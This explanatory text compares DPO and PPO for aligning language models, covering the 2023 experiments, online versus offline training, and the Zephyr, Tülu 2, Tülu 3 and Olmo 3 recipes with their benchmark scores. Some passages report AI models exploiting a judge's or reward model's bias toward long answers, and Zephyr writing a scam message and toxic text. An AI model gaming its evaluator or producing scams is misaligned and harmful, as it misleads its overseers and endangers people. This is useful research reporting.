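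A more important condition is that the comparisons cover the answers the model might write. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives an example with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never writes the third, and the data contains one comparison, which the first answer wins. A model that writes the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time has a perfect DPO loss, because it never writes the rejected answer. PPO would not produce this model, because it computes the KL penalty on the answers the model writes during training, and the penalty for the third answer would be enormous. DPO compares the model with the reference model only on answers in the dataset. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise shows that an answer missing from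 the data provides no preference signal.

The derivation also assumes that the model can represent any set of probabilities. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows how DPO can go wrong when this assumption fails, even with unlimited and accurate data. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model starts by choosing each a third of the time. The model has one adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can't make A more likely without making B less likely.

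If nearly all comparisons are between A and C, DPO increases θ because A is better than C. The increase makes B, the best answer, less likely and lowers the average reward below its starting value of 2. An accurate reward model would give B the highest score, so RLHF would decrease θ.

A real language model has billions of adjustable numbers, but there are vastly more possible answers, so the same kind of conflict can arise. Gopalan and colleagues' modified method, AuxDPO, consistently beat DPO at matching human preferences it had not been trained on. This suggests that the conflict matters at least somewhat in practice, though it is hard to say how much. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also separates the limits on what the model can represent from the properties of DPO's loss.

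### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues first compared the methods on a task where they knew the true reward. They trained GPT-2-large to continue the opening of a film review so that the review was positive. A sentiment classifier supplied the preferences, and its score was the true reward. The team made 22 training runs across all methods, varying how far the model could move from the reference model, and measured the reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence.

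DPO even beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward model's. This suggests PPO was not working well, because both methods have the same objective and PPO with the true reward should have been able to do at least as well as DPO.

For a more realistic test, the team trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts, using human preferences from earlier research. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. With no randomness in word choice, DPO had a win rate of 61% and PPO 57%. PPO got much worse as randomness increased, while DPO was less sensitive to it.

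People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons, with a margin of error of about six points based on 272 responses. When GPT-4 judged the same comparison, it chose DPO 54% of the time if the prompt asked for a concise summary, but only 47% of the time if the prompt did not mention length. The team used the first prompt for its main results because GPT-4's judgments with that prompt agreed better with people's overall.

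The same models then summarized news articles without further training. DPO's win rate against the original summaries was 36%, compared with 26% for PPO, so DPO's advantage was not limited to Reddit posts.

The dialogue test used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and the HH-RLHF data. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the preferred answers in the dataset, and it did about as well as using a reward model to pick the best of 128 samples. The test had no meaningful comparison with PPO, because the team could not find a prompt or setting that made a public PPO model better than the base Pythia model, even though the PPO model was about twice as large, judging from its name. They instead treated best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO.

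The experiments showed that DPO worked with hardly any tuning of β, so it was easy to use. They were weaker evidence that DPO could match a good implementation of PPO, and no model had more than 6 billion parameters.

A later version of AlpacaFarm added a more independent test of DPO, which matched PPO's win rate of 46.8% when both the preference labels and the judges were simulated. The two other methods it tested that trained directly on preference pairs did no better than the SFT model. AlpacaFarm did not include a DPO model trained on human labels, so it doesn't show whether DPO would have matched PPO there too.

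### Comparisons with better-tuned PPO

Xu and colleagues showed how much PPO's results depend on implementation details. They trained a 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, Meta's programming model, and measured the share of introductory problems from a coding test that it solved within five attempts. The SFT model solved 38.6%, and a basic version of PPO reduced this to 18.0%. Rescaling PPO's estimates of each result, as AlpacaFarm had done, raised the score to 38.1%. Larger batches brought it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the model in training brought it to 44.4%.

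With these improvements, PPO did better than DPO. On HH-RLHF dialogues with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, GPT-4 chose PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties. On CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems, PPO solved 22.4% and the SFT model 15.2%, while the DPO model wrote meaningless code and solved none.

The CodeContests result shows that DPO can badly damage a model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because PPO used rewards from running the model's own programs on tests, while DPO used a fixed set of correct and incorrect programs.

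Ivison and colleagues made the comparison fairer by training both methods from the same 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT model on the same preference pairs. Across five datasets, PPO's average score was 0.7 points higher than DPO's. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding, 2.3 at safety and 1.3 at reasoning, but 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. The choice of data mattered much more, since DPO's average ranged from 54.7 with the worst dataset to 61.0 with the best.

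PPO also outscored DPO with the newer Llama 3 8B, 64.9 to 64.1, although one sentence in the paper says the opposite. A larger reward model increased PPO's score to 65.8. But when Ivison and colleagues added more math and coding prompts, the score fell to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3. PPO could evidently still go wrong for experienced researchers, and for a small group, DPO's lower cost and simpler setup may have justified giving up about a point.

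### Offline and online training

PPO also has the advantage of being online, meaning the model keeps writing new answers during training and learns from judgments of them. DPO as published in 2023 is offline and uses a fixed set of answer pairs, which may come from other models.

Xu and colleagues found that DPO did worse on a safety dataset when the model's own answers differed from those in the data. DPO raised a Llama 2 model's share of safe answers only from 41.6% to 55.4%, while PPO raised it to 99.5%. With DPO, the share reached 71.8% when they first fine-tuned the model on the dataset's safe answers to reduce this difference. It reached 99.9% after four rounds of DPO on new answers from the model itself, labeled by a reward model, though these answers were less helpful than PPO's. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had already reported better results from adding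 online data to DPO.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta ran the clearest test in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often DPO received new answers. They also tested GRPO, a relative of PPO that replaces the value model with the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. They trained separate models for mathematics, where software checked the answers, and for general instructions, where a reward model scored them.

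| Training | Math500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 |
| DPO, model that writes answers updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 |

The models were tested on Math500, a set of competition math problems, and on a length-corrected version of AlpacaEval, an automatic test of general answers. Online DPO did about as well as GRPO, and both did far better than offline DPO. Most of offline DPO's disadvantage in this experiment therefore came from its old data, not its loss. The new answers used for DPO did not have to come from the very latest version of the model.

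Online training has its own problems. Answers to general instructions grew longer as the models exploited the reward model's bias toward length, and training on these instructions alone reduced Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. The mathematics models' word choice became less varied. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that online training is prone to this because the model trains on its own answers, including those that have become less varied. Online DPO also loses much of DPO's simplicity, since developers again need to generate text and have a reward model or some other judge. The Meta team used 40 high-end H200 processors for most of its experiments.

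The benefit also varies by task. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, made about 240 training runs with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, mostly on grade-school math problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 58.0% of these problems when trained with a version of GRPO and 49.1% when trained with DPO. On harder competition problems, the five methods Li compared scored within 0.54 points of each other, and the scores were about as close on general tests. Li concludes that the choice of method matters mainly on the kind of task the model trained on, especially where answers need a particular format. Online training showed no advantage on the smallest model, and Li did not test it on the largest.

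*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that better offline methods might still close the gap in some settings. Simple changes to DPO's loss seem unlikely to close it. Li tested 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, and none was significantly better than the original. The SimPO variant was 11.5 points worse than DPO at that size but outperformed it at 7 billion parameters, so results from small models may not hold for larger ones.

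Offline DPO remains useful when new answers are expensive to generate. *OffSeeker* (2026) used it to train an agent for long research tasks without having to run the agent throughout training. The training data was about 21,000 preference pairs made from attempts by an earlier version of the agent.

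## Zephyr and Tülu 2, chatbots trained with DPO on GPT-4's judgments

Zephyr and Tülu 2, two chatbots from late 2023, tested DPO outside its inventors' own experiments. Both used the original offline version, with GPT-4 judging the answers instead of people. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built Zephyr. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, and the University of Washington then applied almost the same recipe to larger models in Tülu 2.

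### Zephyr's recipe

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) started from Mistral 7B, then the strongest base model of its size. For SFT, the team used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had generated. After training on all of it, the model made capitalization mistakes and opened answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalization in the data and filtered out the unhelpful replies, which left about 200,000 dialogues.

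The preference pairs came from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. Four models, picked at random for each prompt from a pool of 17 that ranged from Alpaca to GPT-4, each wrote an answer. The pool included weak and strong models from the same family, so that a family's writing style would not reveal the quality of an answer. GPT-4 then read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

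Zephyr's team treated the answer with the highest average score as preferred and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. The team chose at random, rather than always rejecting the worst answer, to make the comparisons harder and more varied. It ran DPO for three epochs (passes through the data) with β set to 0.1.

The experiments ran on 16 A100 GPUs and typically took two to four hours, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs $64 to $128. This estimate excludes what others had already paid to train Mistral 7B and to generate the OpenAI output in the two datasets.

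### Zephyr's scores

Tunstall and colleagues evaluated Zephyr mainly on two automatic tests, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which has 80 questions in eight areas such as writing, math and coding. Each question has a follow-up, and GPT-4 rates every reply from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval grew out of AlpacaFarm's test, and in 2023 its score was still a win rate against Davinci003, as judged by GPT-4.

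| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 7.34 | 90.6 | 61.4 |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 6.84 | – | 55.4 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 6.86 | 92.7 | 69.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.94 | 89.4 | – |
| GPT-4 | 8.99 | 95.3 | – |

Llama-2-Chat is a Meta chatbot trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback. Zephyr had a tenth of its parameters but beat it on MT-Bench. Llama-2-Chat did slightly better on AlpacaEval, though the difference could be due to chance, and much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

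Zephyr's MT-Bench score is partly due to its base model. Mistral-Instruct, Mistral's own chatbot built on the same base model, matched Llama-2-Chat on the benchmark. Zephyr, with its different training recipe, scored half a point higher.

Zephyr was much weaker than the proprietary models in math and coding. The team picked an example to show how DPO had helped with math, in which a startup spends $8,000 in one year and half as much in the next. The SFT model gave the total as $16,000, and Zephyr correctly gave $12,000. Asked about a third year with spending halved again, Zephyr correctly answered $2,000 but gave the three-year total as $12,000 instead of $14,000.

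### What SFT and DPO each contributed

The team also trained Mistral 7B in four ways, with one epoch for each stage:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT, then SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |

The model trained only with DPO had not learned the chat format. It could answer a question correctly and then keep printing the markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next. Training a model to imitate the best answers in UltraFeedback lowered both scores, so the improvement from DPO did not come simply from seeing good answers.

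Tunstall and colleagues describe the improvement from DPO as large on both tests, but the AlpacaEval score rose by only 0.4 points, and the two AlpacaEval scores each have a standard error of about 1.2. The evidence for DPO in this comparison therefore comes almost entirely from MT-Bench.

After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked nearly every training pair correctly, which is usually a sign of overfitting (memorizing the training data at the expense of new cases). More DPO training still helped. The best model had one epoch of SFT and three of DPO. With more than one epoch of SFT, longer DPO training made the results worse. GPT-4 judged both tests, so they could have missed damage that GPT-4 doesn't notice.

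### Tülu 2

Tunstall and colleagues had left open whether the method would work on much larger models. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, tried it on Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their SFT mixture had 326,154 examples, most of them from other models. The largest part, 114,046 examples, came from ShareGPT, where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT, and 7,708 came from OpenAssistant. The team used the OpenAssistant volunteers' quality ratings to find the best path through each conversation tree, but did not use their rankings for preference training.

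The Tülu 2 team ran DPO on UltraFeedback with Zephyr's settings and were surprised that these worked at every model size. The 70B model was the largest anyone had trained with DPO at the time. Its DPO run took about seven days on a 512-core TPUv3, a cluster of Google's AI chips, which put it well beyond the means of most university groups.

The table shows scores before and after DPO:

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
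|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
| MMLU | 50.4 → 50.7 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 67.3 → 67.8 |
| Grade-school math | 34.0 → 34.5 | 46.0 → 49.5 | 73.0 → 71.5 |
| TydiQA (multilingual) | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |
| Average of seven tests | 54.7 → 56.3 | 61.5 → 61.6 | 73.8 → 72.1 |

AlpacaEval scores rose by 11.2, 10.6 and 8.5 points, while knowledge scores barely changed. Scores on TydiQA, a question-answering test in several languages, fell by 1.9, 13.5 and 17.8 points. For the 70B model, this drop outweighed all the gains. Without TydiQA, its average would have risen by about a point, entirely because of AlpacaEval.

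One likely reason for the drop is that UltraFeedback is mostly in English. Another is that TydiQA is graded on how closely the words of an answer match a short reference, so a correct answer with extra explanation loses points. Neither explains why the larger models lost the most.

Ivison and colleagues also retested Zephyr, using one fixed version of GPT-4 as the judge because AlpacaEval's default version could change. Zephyr's win rate was 86.3%, compared with 94.5% for Llama-2-Chat 70B, and the gap between them grew from two points to eight. Even the 7B version of Llama-2-Chat was slightly ahead, at 87.3%. The choice of judge probably accounts for some of this change, and differences of a few points on AlpacaEval are not very meaningful.

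### GPT-4 as both labeler and judge

GPT-4 provided the judgments used to train Zephyr and Tülu 2, and it also graded both models on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. A model trained this way could score well by matching GPT-4's preferences where they differ from people's. Tunstall and colleagues call this the main limitation of their Zephyr study.

GPT-4's judgments resemble people's on average. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Cui and colleagues reported only 59.7%, but they counted ties as a third verdict, so random guessing would produce 33% agreement. Their human judges agreed with each other at similar rates.

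GPT-4's judgments can match people's on average but differ widely on particular kinds of prompts. Cui and colleagues trained a chatbot with PPO on UltraFeedback and had both GPT-4 and people judge 266 of its answers against other models'. Its average win rate was 67% according to GPT-4 and 64% according to people. But on prompts from UltraChat, GPT-4 gave it 61% and people gave it 46%, while on a set of complex instructions GPT-4 gave it 57% and people gave it 68%.

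Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 for specific biases and found that it gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time when they swapped the order of two very similar answers. It also misjudged math that it could solve itself, because the answers it was reading misled it. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 when it was given a reference solution. GPT-4 seemed to favor its own answers by about 10 percentage points compared with human judges, but the data were too limited to confirm this. Such a bias could also have affected UltraFeedback, since GPT-4 was in the pool of 17 models and would have scored one of its own answers on about a quarter of the prompts.

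### Correcting for length

AlpacaFarm had already found that preference training makes answers longer and that judges like longer answers. Zephyr's answers on AlpacaEval averaged 2,721 characters, compared with 1,090 for the version of GPT-4 that served as the judge. DPO lengthened the 7B Tülu 2 model's answers from 1,248 characters to 1,437.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how much the length of answers could affect win rates on AlpacaEval, which by then used GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the opponent. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

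To correct for this, they fitted a formula that predicts the probability that the judge prefers model *m*'s answer to the opponent *b*'s:

$$\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{len}}}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The θ terms measure the models' general quality. The middle term measures the effect of the length difference Δ_len, where *s* is its standard deviation and tanh limits the effect of extreme differences. The last term allows for how hard the instruction *x* is. Setting the length difference to zero in the fitted formula gives the corrected win rate. For example, if the length term is 0.6 and the others add up to zero, the predicted win probability falls from 0.65 to 0.50.

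With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same instructions. The correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The models that lost the most places were open ones trained with RLHF or related methods. A Mistral model trained with DPO fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were much shorter, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Dubois and colleagues say this fits the suspicion that open models had exploited the judge's bias.

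The bias varies by judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some newer models still favored padded answers, while a Claude model preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that can read images still tended to favor longer answers and their own answers.

### Test questions in the training data

UltraFeedback included all the prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Zephyr had trained on these questions, with pairs that favored the answers GPT-4 had scored highest, so its 57.4% on TruthfulQA, compared with 44.9% for Llama-2-Chat 70B, is not a fair result. Ivison and colleagues noticed the overlap and left TruthfulQA out of their comparisons with models trained on UltraFeedback.

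### Safety

Tunstall and colleagues trained Zephyr to be helpful and left safety for future work. Cui and colleagues had also deliberately left safety conversations out of UltraFeedback. When asked for a scam text message, Zephyr wrote one that offered a free iPhone in return for bank details, then added a disclaimer that the message was for educational purposes.

Ivison and colleagues tested the models on ToxiGen, a set of prompts meant to elicit hateful statements about groups of people. Zephyr's output was toxic 64% of the time, compared with 0% for all three sizes of Llama-2-Chat.

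UltraFeedback alone doesn't explain this result, because training on it reduced the 7B Tülu 2 model's toxic output from 7.0% to 0.5%. The SFT data may matter more. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), which introduced the first Tülu models, a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced toxic output 85.7% of the time before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it on a mixture of human-written data lowered the rate to 34.5%, while fine-tuning it on ShareGPT instead lowered the rate to 0.1%.

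Tülu 2 apparently learned to refuse such requests from the many ChatGPT conversations in its training data. Zephyr did not train on these conversations, and the filters that removed unhelpful replies from UltraChat may have removed refusals too. The two chatbots also had different base models, so this explanation is uncertain.

### Imitating a stronger model

In May 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues had warned in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that distillation copies a model's style more than its abilities. They fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's output. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the models did not improve on general tests of knowledge and coding, and more imitation data didn't help. One answer about machine learning had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an overview,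 a list and a summary, but was completely wrong.

Larger base models improved the scores. Narrow imitation also helped, with training on about 6,000 factual questions and answers from ChatGPT greatly improving accuracy on similar questions. The study covered SFT, not preference training, but Tülu 2's results after DPO fit the warning fairly well, since its AlpacaEval score rose sharply and its MMLU score hardly changed.

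Distillation also raised a legal question. The Alpaca team had pointed out in March 2023 that OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competing models, and released Alpaca only for academic research. It was less clear whether those terms bound someone who downloaded output that others had posted. Gudibande and colleagues collected their general training data this way, without using OpenAI's API. Zephyr and Tülu 2 also relied on existing datasets full of OpenAI output, so a company that wanted to sell a chatbot built on them faced a legal risk that was hard to assess.

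### What later open recipes kept and replaced

A year later, in *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) described Zephyr and Tülu 2 as outdated on many metrics. They kept SFT and DPO, but took some of the answers in their preference pairs from the SFT model being trained. They removed training data that overlapped with their tests, set aside some tests that they did not look at during development, and used new training datasets with permissive licenses.

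They also added a third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model gets a reward only if a program confirms that its answer is correct, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a math problem. This avoids the biases of a learned reward model but works only where a program can check the answer.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used the same three stages for a model whose developers released everything, including the data for the base model. Their RL stage also used a language model as the judge for some tasks that a program can't check. The table shows how scores changed by stage:

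| Test | Tülu 3 405B: SFT | DPO | RLVR | Olmo 3 Think 7B: SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| Safety | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

MATH consists of competition problems, and IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of words. In both models, DPO raised the AlpacaEval score, even after correction for length, but lowered the MATH score. Reinforcement learning then raised the MATH score above its level before DPO. However, DPO improved Olmo 3's score on the 2025 AIME, a harder competition, from 57.6 to 62.7.

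For this version of Olmo 3, the team no longer needed a judge to create preference pairs. It had two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion, answer the same prompt, and treated the larger model's answer as preferred. Further SFT on the larger model's answers made Olmo 3 worse, but DPO on these pairs made it better. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the difference between the two answers matters more than the quality of either.

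The 200,000 prompts in these pairs included 32,778 from UltraFeedback and 1,762 from OpenAssistant. The team also included nearly 12,000 safety prompts and 4,078 from a multilingual dataset, which addressed two gaps in the 2023 recipes.

Olmo 3's results also suggest that the warning about imitation no longer holds for reasoning, at least with far more data and a stronger base model. Its SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples, mostly worked solutions from other models, and brought the 7B version to 94.4% on MATH. But a fully open model is expensive. The 32B version took about 56 days on up to 1,024 H100 GPUs and cost an estimated $2.75 million. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning took nine of those days.

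In 2026, some open projects replaced offline DPO. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compared several options for training after SFT. The SFT model scored 80.2 on IFEval, compared with 80.0 after offline DPO, 86.1 after online DPO, and 89.6 after reinforcement learning followed by online DPO. *Rufus-Air* (2026) instead used reinforcement learning with a publicly available reward model, and lowered the scores of overlong answers. Offline DPO is still in use. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, uses Tülu 3's sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR.

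These projects still depend on other developers' models, but less on OpenAI's. Olmo 3 learned mostly from Qwen models and DeepSeek R1, and its team removed SFT data with non-commercial or unclear licenses. Rufus-Air's reward model is also based on Qwen. Anyone can download these models, so a later group can rerun the same version. That was not possible with the GPT-4 version that scored UltraFeedback once OpenAI withdrew it.
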